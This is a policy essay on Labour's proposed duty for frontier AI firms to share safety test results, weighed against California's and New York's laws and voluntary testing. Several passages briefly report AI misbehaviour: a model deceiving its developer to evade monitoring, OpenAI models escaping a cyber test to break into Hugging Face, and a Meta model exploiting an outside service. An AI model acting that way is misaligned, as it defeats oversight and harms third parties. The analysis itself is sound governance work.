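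Kyle gave no deadline for sharing results either. Officials could do little with results that arrived on the day of release except prepare for trouble. Results sent thirty days earlier could become outdated, because the company would still be adjusting the model and might change how it behaves. A sensible rule would need an early deadline and a duty to send corrections.

Labour identified the recipient of the results only as "the government" and said the institute would use them. The institute had no separate legal existence, so a law passed at that time would presumably have made the technology secretary the recipient, whose department was also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. Making the institute a separate body, as Kyle later proposed, would ease the conflict between these roles, but would not by itself oblige companies to send it their results.

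The proposal did not settle whether test results would stay confidential. The results can reveal how a company builds its models, and the most serious ones describe how to get dangerous help from a product already on sale. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a government department for documents it holds, with exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material. Companies would want to know in advance that those exemptions applied, and whether Britain could pass the results to other governments, as the Bletchley participants had planned to do with the results of their own tests.

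Labour also did not announce a penalty. There was a recent British model for fining very large companies in the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023 and lets the regulator Ofcom fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Detecting violations may be harder than punishing them, because officials cannot easily tell that a result is missing if they never knew about the test. The person most likely to tell them is an employee.

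Most of the companies that mattered were based abroad. National Technology News' *AI firms would be made to share test data under Labour government* described the duty as covering companies "operating in the UK", which seems to be the reporter's phrase and could mean companies with a British office or companies with British customers. Having British customers is the better test, because otherwise a company could escape the duty by closing its office. A duty to share results is at least easier to apply to foreign companies than advance reporting is, because by the time there are results the model exists and the company usually has some idea whether it will sell it in Britain.

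### Three difficult cases

A developer could do very little testing and still comply fully with a duty to share results. For example, it could send its model 20 requests for help with a chemical weapon before release. If the model refused them all, the company would only have to forward that result to the government.

The result is nearly worthless. If a model gives dangerous help on a proportion *p* of such requests, the chance that it refuses *n* independent requests in a row is

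(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that helps with about one request in seven still has a 5% chance of a clean record over 20 requests, so that record is compatible with such a model at the usual standard of statistical confidence. With 200 requests and no failures, the highest compatible rate falls to about 1.5%. A duty to share results also rewards careless companies that run few tests, since a company that runs 2,000 will almost certainly find something embarrassing to report. Making companies say what they test for would expose some of the gaps, but the remedy is the November duty to test, provided that someone sets a minimum standard, and sharing results is not much use without it.

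A company might also never release its best model, and instead keep it for its own engineers to use in writing code and designing the next one. A duty that takes effect on release would not cover this model, although it could still be stolen or behave in ways its developers did not intend. Kyle's wording covers this case better than the Bletchley agreement, which was built around testing before and after deployment. He spoke of companies "engaging in that kind of research and development", so on a natural reading the duty would begin with the research. But if an American company keeps the model in America, the company's only connection with Britain may be some other product it sells there. Parliament would have to attach the duty to the company rather than the model, and Labour did not say whether it would do this.

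The last case is a bad result found after release. A company tests its model properly, sends the government good results and releases it. Four months later, its staff discover that breaking a request into small steps gets the model to give detailed help with a cyberattack. "All of the test data" has no cut-off, so it would cover the new result, but without a deadline the company could wait until its next scheduled report. If an outside researcher made the discovery, it might not be covered, because the company would not have run a test. A careful law would require prompt reporting of any serious finding, whoever made it. Even then, nothing Labour had announced would have given the government power to withdraw the model.

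### The laws in California and New York

Two American states have since passed laws that settle many of these details. California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the law has been in force since January 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version, much closer to California's, on 27 March 2026. The new wording appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reported that by late November 2026 the state had opened a portal on which large developers must register by 1 January, and its attorney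 general had announced a unit to enforce AI law.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies.

| | Labour, February 2024 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
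| Results covered | "All of the test data" | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| When due | Not stated | By the day of release; normally every three months for internal use | By the day of release; normally every three months for internal use |
| Recipient | The government | The public for released models; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public for released models; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use |
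| Confidentiality | Not stated | Companies may redact what they publish; reports to the state are exempt from public records law | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | Not stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Companies based elsewhere | Not stated | No express limit by location | Covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |

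Kyle wanted companies to give their full results to the government, with no promise of publication. California and New York chose nearly the opposite. They require large companies to publish summaries, and the state receives nothing more about the testing of a released model unless something goes wrong. Citizens and rival researchers learn more this way, but officials learn less, because a company will not publish details of how its model helped with a weapon. It may redact such details for public safety, and must then keep the full version for five years.

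Neither state sets a minimum standard of testing. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The developer with 20 test requests could therefore write an undemanding framework and comply with it. The difference is that everyone could read the framework, and the company would face a penalty for departing from it.

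Independent checking is also weak. Companies must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they may not have involved any. The New York bill originally required third-party auditors, but neither state's final law includes this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which adds independent audits and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks.

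Both laws require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to it.

The California and New York laws are weaker on bad results found after release. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition mostly requires that harm has already happened, such as a death after someone steals the model or its developer loses control of it. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.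 If a developer discovered that a released model gave detailed help with cyberattacks, that would not count if nobody had yet used the help. Kyle's broad wording would have covered that discovery, although it set no deadline.

The definition of catastrophe is also narrow. It covers only single incidents of certain kinds that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds include a model giving expert-level help with weapons, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. Misinformation and threats to elections, which Kyle had raised in November 2023, are not covered unless they lead to such an incident.

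The revenue test also leaves a gap for the new entrants Kyle wanted to reach. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a model above the threshold and have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. It would have to report critical incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply to large developers.

California's law partly addresses the problem of hidden results by barring companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach to the attorney general. New York's lawmakers removed similar protections from their bill before it passed.

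## Arguments for and against replacing voluntary agreements with law

Both parties expected binding rules eventually, so they disagreed about whether to legislate before anyone understood the risks well, and about how far to trust the companies until then.

Labour did not publish its case as a single argument, but it is easy enough to assemble from what Kyle and his colleagues said in 2023 and 2024. It has five premises:

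- Frontier models carry serious risks, as Sunak himself had said.
- The government cannot rely on companies to share information voluntarily.
- Parliament acted too late on social media.
- Rules for a few companies can be binding without burdening everyone else.
- The United States and the EU were already acting.

### Agreement about the risks

A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak warned in a speech that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely case people could lose control of it. Ministers took a similar view in the UK government's response to the white paper consultation, which Donelan presented to Parliament on 6 February 2024. They wrote that companies were building systems faster than governments could make them safe, and that "we do not fully understand what the most powerful systems are capable of".

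A House of Lords committee had just reported that fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems. But it also thought that catastrophe, though unlikely, could not be ruled out, partly because there might be no early warning. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Someone who doubted the extinction risk could still support much of Labour's proposal, because cyberattacks and terrorist material were reason enough for testing.

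The 2024 case for legislation relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities, as Ritchie concedes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 essay urging a Labour government under Andy Burnham to legislate. The evidence is now much better. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got out of a cyber test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

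### The government's case for waiting

Donelan's response came two days after Kyle promised on the BBC to introduce a statutory code. In it, ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, "once understanding of risk has matured". They argued that until then, even highly targeted rules could fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. In a written statement the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces, Donelan added that legislating too soon could place undue burdens on businesses.

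The worry that a law would soon become outdated was reasonable, because the AI Safety Institute was still learning how to test models. By 2026 companies were selling agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. If Parliament had passed a law in 2024 listing required tests designed for chatbots, those tests would have missed much of what could go wrong with agents.

The argument has less force against what Labour proposed. Officials can ask companies to report training plans and hand over test results before knowing which tests are right, and reading the results would help them find out. Donelan's department described its first challenge as "one of knowledge". A reporting law would still need a threshold and a definition of a safety test, and both could become outdated, but Parliament could let ministers update them by regulation. The department was itself proposing thresholds that could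 change quickly.

Ministers also set conditions for changing their minds. They would consider legislation only if:

- existing measures were no longer adequate and they had found a targeted remedy
- they were not confident that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risk
- a new law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition

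In *Rishi bides his time on AI*, a Politico newsletter published that morning before the full text came out, Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke complained that the government had set no tests or thresholds that would trigger a law. The complaint looks slightly unfair given this list of conditions, but the conditions contain no dates or figures, and only ministers would judge whether they had been met. The condition about "all relevant parties" is the most definite, because a single important company that refused to cooperate would seem to meet it. Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke also argued for patience, since the EU was about to find out how hard such a law is to enforce and Britain could watch before writing its own.

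In the Commons on 21 February, Kyle cited the response against Donelan, saying that the government's white paper accepted the need for mandatory reporting in all jurisdictions. This was a loose paraphrase. Ministers had written of "mandatory measures" and "targeted mandatory interventions", and had mentioned mandatory reporting only as something that countries such as the United States were beginning to explore. They had accepted that a law would come, but not that it would be the one Labour proposed.

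Donelan said that she would "not take any lectures from the Opposition" and argued that voluntary testing already worked, pointing to the Institute's pre-deployment testing (Parallel Parliament). About two months later, reporters were disputing this. She did not use the better argument in her own paper, that a premature law might be a bad one.

### Whether companies gave access in spring 2024

According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the late April 2024 Politico report, Google DeepMind had given the Institute access before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the Center described as the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the Institute time to test it.

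This may explain Donelan's answer in the Commons. The Institute had announced in early February that it had started pre-deployment testing, and her answer could have been true even if it had tested only one company's models.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should only have to comply with American rules. People at other labs worried about leaks of commercial secrets and slower releases.

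A law would not remove Clark's practical difficulty, because someone would still have to decide which version of a model is close enough to final, how testers connect to it securely and how long they have. Meta's objection is about jurisdiction, and Parliament could answer it by applying the duty to any company that sells in Britain.

The worry that testing slows releases is a good argument for making it compulsory. A company that waits three weeks for testers gives a three-week lead to any rival that does not. Each company then has a reason to skip the wait, even if all of them think testing is worthwhile. A law that made every company wait would remove that advantage. Ministers had partly accepted this in February, when they wrote that competition between companies was intense and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good.

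The Institute was also partly to blame. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that companies wanted the Institute to work faster, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a fault.

Readers of the Center's newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether the companies had broken any promise. One suspected that Politico had garbled the story. Another read Sunak's speech and the official press release and concluded that there had probably been a handshake agreement, whose spirit the companies had violated, but no specific written commitment. The Center then revised its opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

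Even if the companies did not break a promise, the government is in an awkward position, because a country cannot rely on an undertaking that nobody can state six months later. A signed contract with each company, specifying a number of days and a level of access, would have removed the vagueness without a statute.

That May, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, argued in *Safety first?* that the current approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace it. In *Governance of AI*, published the same month, the Commons science and technology committee recommended only that the next government be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

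### Voluntary access since then

Access to models improved, and *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the Institute had tested 16 in a year by November 2024, including one from OpenAI. Officials said companies came forward because the Institute was "world leading", but thought legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. The total does not show how many of the tests took place before release.

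Labour ministers later made stronger claims. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems were widely used. On 8 July 2026 he told Parliament that the Institute already received pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models, as eWeek reported, and that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. His position was very close to what Donelan had said in 2024.

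Access to models did not give the British government influence over their release. Ritchie's example is Mythos, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic chose which businesses could use it early to prepare their defences. The Institute examined the model, but the government had no formal say in the plan. The duties Labour proposed in 2023 and 2024 would not have changed this, since they covered information and testing but gave no power over release.

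The arrangement then broke down, though the companies had little to do with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models. Narayan announced that month that the Institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

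The episode supports Labour's premise that voluntary access is unreliable, but a British statute would have done little to make it more reliable. If the US government forbids a company to share a model, the company cannot also obey a British law requiring it to do so. Britain could threaten to keep the product out of its market, but that would also hurt British customers.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagreed about safety. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test. Both disclosures count in favour of the voluntary approach, but disclosure is the hardest of the three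 to judge because outsiders only learn about the incidents that a company discloses or a victim notices.

Clark, who found pre-release testing difficult in 2024, has since moved towards regulation. Ritchie quotes him as calling the attention people now pay when a company changes its own safety rules "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing".

### The Online Safety Act comparison

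Kyle's promise not to repeat the mistakes of social media supports more than one conclusion. The usual evidence is the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Kirsty Innes, director of technology policy at Labour Together, a think tank close to the party, told TIME in July 2024 that the Act had taken six years from first proposal to signature. The government published its first consultation paper in October 2017, a white paper in April 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021. The Act became law in October 2023, but companies' duties on illegal content did not begin until March 2025 because Ofcom first had to write codes of practice.

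On that timetable, a law that Kyle proposed in November 2023 would pass in late 2029 and take effect in 2031. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute gave a shorter estimate. He told Politico that legislation takes a year or longer, but that in a similar period systems like ChatGPT had gone from a niche research area to the most quickly adopted digital product in history.

Waiting to understand a risk before drafting a law can seriously delay legislation. If understanding the risk takes three years and passing a law takes three more, a government that does one after the other needs six years. A government that starts drafting at once might need only three or four, though it will have to revise its draft as it learns and may waste some of the work.

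Innes said that people's experiences online had changed radically during those six years, and that "it doesn't make sense for that to be your main way of responding" to technological change. She was questioning legislation as a tool rather than concluding that Parliament should simply have started sooner, so her view is closer to Donelan's fear of outdated rules than to Kyle's demand for urgent ones.

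One way to satisfy both concerns is to pass a short Act and leave the details to bodies that can change them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow bill on frontier safety that leaves thresholds, model access and reporting formats mostly to competent authorities. Such a bill would probably also move faster than the Online Safety Act, which covered thousands of services and had ministers arguing about free speech for much of its passage, because a duty on a few companies to share test results raises fewer free speech arguments.

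One argument against legislating is that a rushed law gets too little scrutiny. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned in TIME against "a hastily thrown together policy that stifles innovation and does not protect human rights". Smith (2026) raised a similar concern in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* when ministers added a clause on AI to a cybersecurity bill in October 2026. She wrote that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models, and that Parliament would probably have only one day to examine it.

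Social media had already visibly harmed people when the government began drafting legislation on it, whereas in early 2024 the worst harms from frontier AI were still predictions. Unlike delay over social media, which was known to cause harm, delay over AI might have caused none.

The comparison with social media works better as an argument about access to information. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Until then, the people drafting the law lacked information that the company had about its own product. A minister who cannot see an AI company's safety tests is in much the same position, and a legal duty to share them is a fairly direct remedy.

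In the Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2024) transcript for 21 February, Donelan lists the Online Safety Act among her department's achievements shortly before Kyle's question. Labour has not legislated quickly either. Three years after Kyle promised to act urgently, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

### Rules for a handful of companies

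The duties Kyle proposed would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Ministers intended the same for any rules of their own, and described "a pro-innovation case" for requirements on the small number of organisations that build highly capable general-purpose models. On the day of the government's response, Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) reported that start-ups building with the technology seemed reassured by the UK's approach.

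Ritchie argues that narrow rules could reduce the total burden. If the government wants chatbots to resist jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, it can ask the handful of companies that train the models. Otherwise it must ask thousands of businesses that only use the models and lack the expertise and access to fix the problem. Britain already regulates both the use and the design of cars, through rules on driving and seatbelts.

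Labour's law could also have hurt businesses it didn't cover, if developers responded by releasing models late in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence of how Labour's law would have affected releases. Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial choices. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the whole gap between Britain and the EU, which is unlikely, it would account for four releases in every hundred. But one of those could be an important model, and British security teams would be at a disadvantage if they got it months after attackers did.

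The law may also not stay narrow. Ministers noted in 2024 that voluntary agreements would be much harder to run if more companies built highly capable systems. A law would bind the new companies too, but it might then cover twenty companies rather than a handful. The hardest newcomers to regulate would be developers who publish their model weights. The committee found that Chinese companies were increasingly doing this, and that such models are difficult to control once released. A British duty would fall mainly on companies with British offices and customers, which were already the most likely to cooperate.

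### The American and European examples

When Kyle told MPs that the United States and the EU had already acted, he was arguing that Britain was falling behind. He was also implying that a British law would add little to companies' obligations, because they would soon be giving similar information to other governments. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US and UK jointly commit to safety testing AI models* includes a report from spring 2024 that the EU's AI Act, like President Biden's order, required developers of powerful models to disclose safety test results.

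The low cost also weakens the case for legislating. If the United States and the European Union were collecting the test results anyway, Britain could perhaps have obtained them from its allies, and its agreement with the United States to test models jointly was a step in that direction. But that would work only while those allies kept collecting the results and were willing to share them.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the American half of the premise no longer held. American testing then rested on agreements much like Britain's. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the US institute early access to major new models in August 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). In May 2026 the US government added Google, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the two earlier deals, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier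 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The country Kyle held up as a model had therefore moved to the kind of voluntary agreements he wanted Britain to replace. Two American states, including California, and the EU had by then created binding duties, so a defender of the premise would now have to cite their laws instead of US federal policy.

### Whether compulsion would damage cooperation

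Voluntary access gives the Institute help and information that would be hard to define in law. A willing company might lend testers an engineer, give them a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, or mention a worrying result before anyone has written it up. If the same information could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve each of these first. In February 2024 companies asked what would happen if the Institute found a fault, which suggests that they were nervous even though little would have happened.

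The Tony Blair Institute favoured a bill but did not want the AI Safety Institute to become a regulator, because that would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. Ritchie calls the fear that companies would stop talking to the AI Safety Institute a "more serious concern" than the claim that it already gives enough protection. He proposes a separate regulator, with strict limits on what the AI Safety Institute can pass to it. He adds that companies already trust the AI Safety Institute not to share confidential information with existing regulators such as Ofcom.

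If the Institute found that a model due for release next week gave reliable help with a biological weapon, and the company disagreed, strict limits on sharing information could keep the Institute from telling the regulator. The regulator would then be unable to use its powers when they were most needed. Companies would worry about an exception for severe dangers, but a narrow one is probably still acceptable, because the government should not be relying on a company that hides a result that serious.

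Ritchie also thinks voluntary cooperation could fade without any law. Companies currently receive expert testing for free, but as models become more dangerous, a warning from the Institute might expose a company to a negligence claim if it releases the model and someone is harmed. Companies may then prefer not to have their models tested. It is hard to say how likely this is, since the Institute's access had mostly widened up to the summer of 2026.

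Kyle's proposal of February 2024 did not clearly separate the Institute's role as a partner that depended on the companies' goodwill from its role as a user of results they were compelled to hand over. In government, Labour described the Institute's role in softer terms. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers said that putting the Institute on a statutory footing would strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, while separate legislation would bind the companies.

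Proposals for legislation differ on who should hold the new powers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought amendments in autumn 2026 on statutory powers for the Institute itself. In November the Commons committee recommended a regulator separate from the Institute, with powers to require independent checks and to delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's version better protects cooperation between the Institute and the companies, but the regulator would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, and the Institute and the companies are already competing for them.

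## Who worked on the policy, and the AI strategy Labour promised

As a shadow minister, Peter Kyle had a few advisers and otherwise relied on think tanks, employees lent by companies, and trips that donors paid for. A minister would have a department of civil servants and lawyers to work out a new duty on AI companies.

Labour had some knowledge of technology within the party. Dawood's industry sources pointed to Darren Jones and Alex Davies-Jones, two frontbenchers who had chaired the think tank Labour Digital. Innovate Cambridge, a local science and technology initiative, also hosted Kyle for a day of meetings on AI policy with business leaders and University of Cambridge researchers. But critics have since argued that outside organisations shaped Labour's technology policy, and some of those organisations clearly had the opportunity to do so.

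The evidence that outsiders wrote the frontier duties is weak. The best available check is timing. Kyle announced the duties on reporting, testing and security on 2 November 2023, before most of the outside help came.

The evidence also varies in quality. MPs have to declare donations, so the register is reliable on who gave what and when, but each entry describes the help only briefly and doesn't record what came of it. On-the-record remarks show what a person thought about AI. A press report from an unnamed source may be right about who was writing the policy, but readers cannot tell whether the source was present. To show that someone wrote a particular clause, you would want a draft, an account from a person who worked on it, or an earlier paper with the same wording. No such evidence seems to have come to light for the frontier duties.

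### What Kyle declared

Six of Kyle's declarations in TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests* are for help with his technology brief, worth just under £118,000 in total.

| Donor | Support | Dates | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute | Travel, food and accommodation in Brussels | 23–25 October 2023 | £1,694 |
| Public Digital | An employee, four days a week | 8 January–8 April 2024 | £33,280 |
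| Lord Sainsbury | Flights, travel and accommodation for a US visit | 2–14 February 2024 | £10,906.62 |
| Hakluyt | A driver in San Francisco on the same visit | February 2024 | £2,758.95 |
| Public Digital | An employee, four days a week | 9 April–9 July 2024 | £33,280 |
| Faculty | An employee, one day a week | 1 May–28 June 2024 | £36,000 |

Kyle also declared money with no stated purpose, including £50,000 from Simon Ruddick, a private donor, in November 2023. Some of it may have paid for advisers.

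Only the Brussels trip came before the November announcement.

### The lent staff

The employee of Public Digital, a technology consultancy, worked on "policy relating to my Shadow Science, Innovation and Technology brief", a description broad enough to cover anything from research budgets to frontier models. The news site openDemocracy, which investigated Labour's links with technology firms in 2026, identified her as Emily Middleton and reported that she had previously been on secondment to the think tank Labour Together.

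After the election, Emily Middleton joined Kyle's department as a senior civil servant. Newman (2024), in *Did the Civil Service Commission know about Emily Middleton's "political activity"*, gave her job title as director general for "Digital Centre Design". The job title suggests she worked on the government's own digital services, which have little to do with testing frontier models, and may hint at what she did in opposition. The row over her appointment was about civil service recruitment. A question in the House of Lords, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Emily Middleton* (2024), asked whether Kyle had told the department's top official about the donation.

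She arrived two months after Kyle announced the frontier duties and four weeks before he promised a "statutory code" on the BBC. She could have helped with that promise, but the only link is that she had already arrived when he made it.

Faculty sells AI software and advice. Its employee was lent to provide "technical expertise and policy research on AI", the closest match in the register to the frontier proposals. But the loan started in May 2024, six months after the November announcement and three months after the BBC interview, so neither can have resulted from it. The promise made during the loan was Kyle's on 12 June to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing.

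Faculty had a commercial interest in that promise. Beetham notes in *Chips with everything*, a critical essay from the week after the election, that the company supplied safety testing services to the Institute. It might well have gained from a stronger Institute and compulsory testing, and the duties would not have applied to it because it did not train frontier models itself. Its interest therefore probably lay in stronger rules, whereas the usual worry about lent staff is that they weaken them. There is no sign, however, that the employee suggested the policy or worked on it.

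The declared values are a poor guide to influence. Public Digital's figure works out at £640 a day for about a hundred days' work for Kyle, and Faculty's at £4,000 a day or more, or around £600 an hour on openDemocracy's estimate, for eight or nine days. The most likely explanation is that the companies valued their staff differently, perhaps one by salary and the other by the rate it charged clients.

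### Labour Together and Kirsty Innes

On 5 July 2024 the newsletter Transformer wrote that Kirsty Innes, Labour Together's director of technology policy, "has been reported to be" effectively writing the party's AI policy. It did not say who had reported this, so the claim is hard to check.

It is plausible, given how close Labour Together was to the leadership. According to the New Statesman, the group began as a haven for Labour moderates during Jeremy Corbyn's leadership, then served Keir Starmer's campaign to succeed him, and grew from three full-time staff to around 50. The magazine thought it unusual how far Starmer's project had "outsourced policy advice". In a guide to Labour's technology advisers, Sifted put Innes in the "second orbit", helping the party with workable ideas on subjects such as digital inclusion and regional productivity. None of this would appear in Kyle's register,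 because a think tank that advises a shadow minister without lending him staff has not made a donation.

Innes's public remarks don't sound much like those of someone who had just written the frontier duties. Three weeks after Kyle announced them, she told Dawood that Labour was concentrating on people's lives "here and now", not on Silicon Valley or what might happen in 50 years. Labour Together's survey had found that the public worried most about misinformation, job losses, and AI that monitors or controls people at work. Kyle cited misinformation when he announced the duties, but reporting a training run in advance doesn't address job losses or workplace monitoring. Innes was doubtful about relying on legislation and recommended "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

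People sometimes draft policies they would not have chosen, and "AI policy" covers far more than frontier models. Innes probably did a good deal of work on Labour's general approach to AI and may have commented on the frontier duties, but it is a guess that she wrote them.

### The Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, paid for Kyle to attend what he declared as "a short programme, discussing science and tech policy" in Brussels. He returned eight days before announcing the frontier duties. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, and the trip may have influenced Kyle's complaint on 2 November that the United States and the EU had left Britain behind. But the duties look much more like President Biden's executive order, which came out after Kyle got back, than the AI Act. The order was public and short on this point, so a shadow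 minister's office could have adapted it in a day or two without a think tank's help.

In public, the institute focused mostly on using AI to improve public services and the economy. Clarke (2024) reported in Politico that Blair told the institute's conference, five days after the election, that technology was the "only" "game changer" for the new government. According to Democracy for Sale's *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, Blair took the same line in private, telling Kyle after the election that there was "no other route to growth".

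The institute supported a narrow bill on frontier safety. One of its executive directors, Sam Sharps, spoke alongside Matt Rodda, the shadow AI minister, at a public event on what AI regulation should look like under Labour (listed in Labour Digital's *Making AI progressive*). This shows that the institute took part in the debate, but not that it drafted the policy.

Staff also moved between these organisations. The political blog Guido Fawkes, which is hostile to Labour, reported that Innes had spent four years at the Tony Blair Institute before joining Labour Together, and that she later became a special adviser in the technology department. Middleton had worked at Labour Together before working in Kyle's office. Counting the think tanks and the lent staff as separate influences on Labour would therefore probably overstate how many different opinions Kyle was hearing.

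### The visit to the United States

Kyle's visit in February 2024 is the best-documented contact between Labour and the companies it proposed to regulate. *Labour's Peter Kyle set for AI talks with tech giants* (Daly, 2024) listed Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google, Apple, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic among those he planned to see. Party officials said the talks with AI labs would be about improving public services, for instance with faster cancer scans and personalised lesson plans.

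Kyle's declaration does not support Beetham's description of the visit as "think-tank-funded". Lord Sainsbury, who paid for most of the trip, is a Labour donor, and Hakluyt is a consultancy. openDemocracy pointed out that Hakluyt has a financial interest in AI through an investment fund.

Kyle's meetings with officials were probably the most relevant to the frontier proposals. Manancourt and colleagues reported that on Monday 5 February he met people from the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the National AI Advisory Committee. Biden's order made the Commerce Department responsible for the rules on reporting large training runs, so its staff could have told him what had been difficult about setting a threshold. Any such advice did not show in his later proposals, since Labour never gave a figure.

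Kyle promised to make companies share test results in the BBC interview on the Sunday, the day before those meetings, so the promise did not come from the visit. Daly's article, published the evening before the interview, already described mandatory safety reporting as Labour policy.

It is harder to rule out that the companies softened the policy. Beetham argues that Kyle quickly reassured big technology firms afterwards that Labour would demand little of them. In her view, labs that release their own safety data are still marking their own homework. She has a point about the tone, since by June Kyle was saying that he did not want to disrupt the voluntary code. But Labour had limited the duties to a few companies in November, before he met any of them on this trip, and had never proposed a power to stop a release. In June he was also facing an election in which Labour wanted business support,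 so either lobbying or ordinary campaign caution could explain the softer line.

### The AI strategy

In March 2024 Kyle told a conference held by techUK, the tech industry's trade body, that Labour was writing an AI strategy. The strategy would look at "deployment and the uptake of AI technology in the public and private sectors", according to UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle*. He wanted small business owners to have everyday AI tools and said that public trust was essential to wider adoption. In the same speech he promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up regulators' decisions. UKTN understood that the strategy could appear within weeks.

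The strategy had not appeared by 14 May, when Kyle spoke at a Labour business dinner at the Science Museum in London. "In a couple of weeks' time you'll see the launch of the AI strategy," he said, according to City AM's *Labour to launch AI strategy within a ‘couple of weeks’*. The date follows from NotLtd's *Labour to launch ‘ambitious’ AI strategy to bolster technology credentials*, which places the dinner on a Tuesday, and from City AM's report, published the day after the dinner and the week before the Seoul summit. City AM described Labour as having been "tight-lipped" about AI so far, but quoted Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill before Parliament, who had seen more positive signs that Labour intended to legislate.

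The strategy was due around 28 May on Kyle's timetable. Sunak called the general election on 22 May, and Labour does not appear to have published the strategy before polling day or since.

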